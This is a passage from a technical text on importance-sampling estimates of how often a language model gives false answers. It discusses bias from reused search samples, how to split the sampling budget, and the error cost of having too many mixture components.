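Reuse can also bias the estimate upwards, because a search often stops when it succeeds. Suppose a researcher draws naive samples until the first false answer appears and reports one divided by the number of draws. If the true probability of a false answer is 10⁻⁴, this estimate averages 9.2 × 10⁻⁴, about nine times too high.

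*Adaptive importance sampling via minimization of estimators* (2015) notes that, in general, an estimate may be biased if it reuses the samples used to choose the proposal. Discovery samples can still contribute, but only if the researcher fixed their proposal and the number of draws beforehand and weights them by the density that actually produced them. *The square root rule for adaptive importance sampling* (2019) works with this kind of scheme, where each round's estimate is unbiased given everything from earlier rounds.

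The search and the estimate share the same budget. *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2017) analyses this division for a two-stage method and points out that a large first stage leaves too little for the second. If the first stage is too small, it may miss a route, and new samples from the mixture will rarely show that it was missed.

Finding too many routes can also increase the error. A mixture with a component for each library route and a 10% share for the target model had a relative error of 1.2% with 1,000 samples. If the search also finds 18 kinds of false answer with negligible probability, and each gets a component with the same share as a library route, the share for each library route falls from 45% to 4.5% and the error rises to about 10%. A small trial run can show which components contribute almost nothing, and the researcher can then reduce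 their shares before drawing the final sample.

Grouping mistakes do less damage, because a language model trained on a group that contains both route A and route B can still produce both. Even if only 1% of the group's answers came from route B, the mixture would take that route in about 0.9% of its samples, and 1,000 samples would give an error of about 13%.
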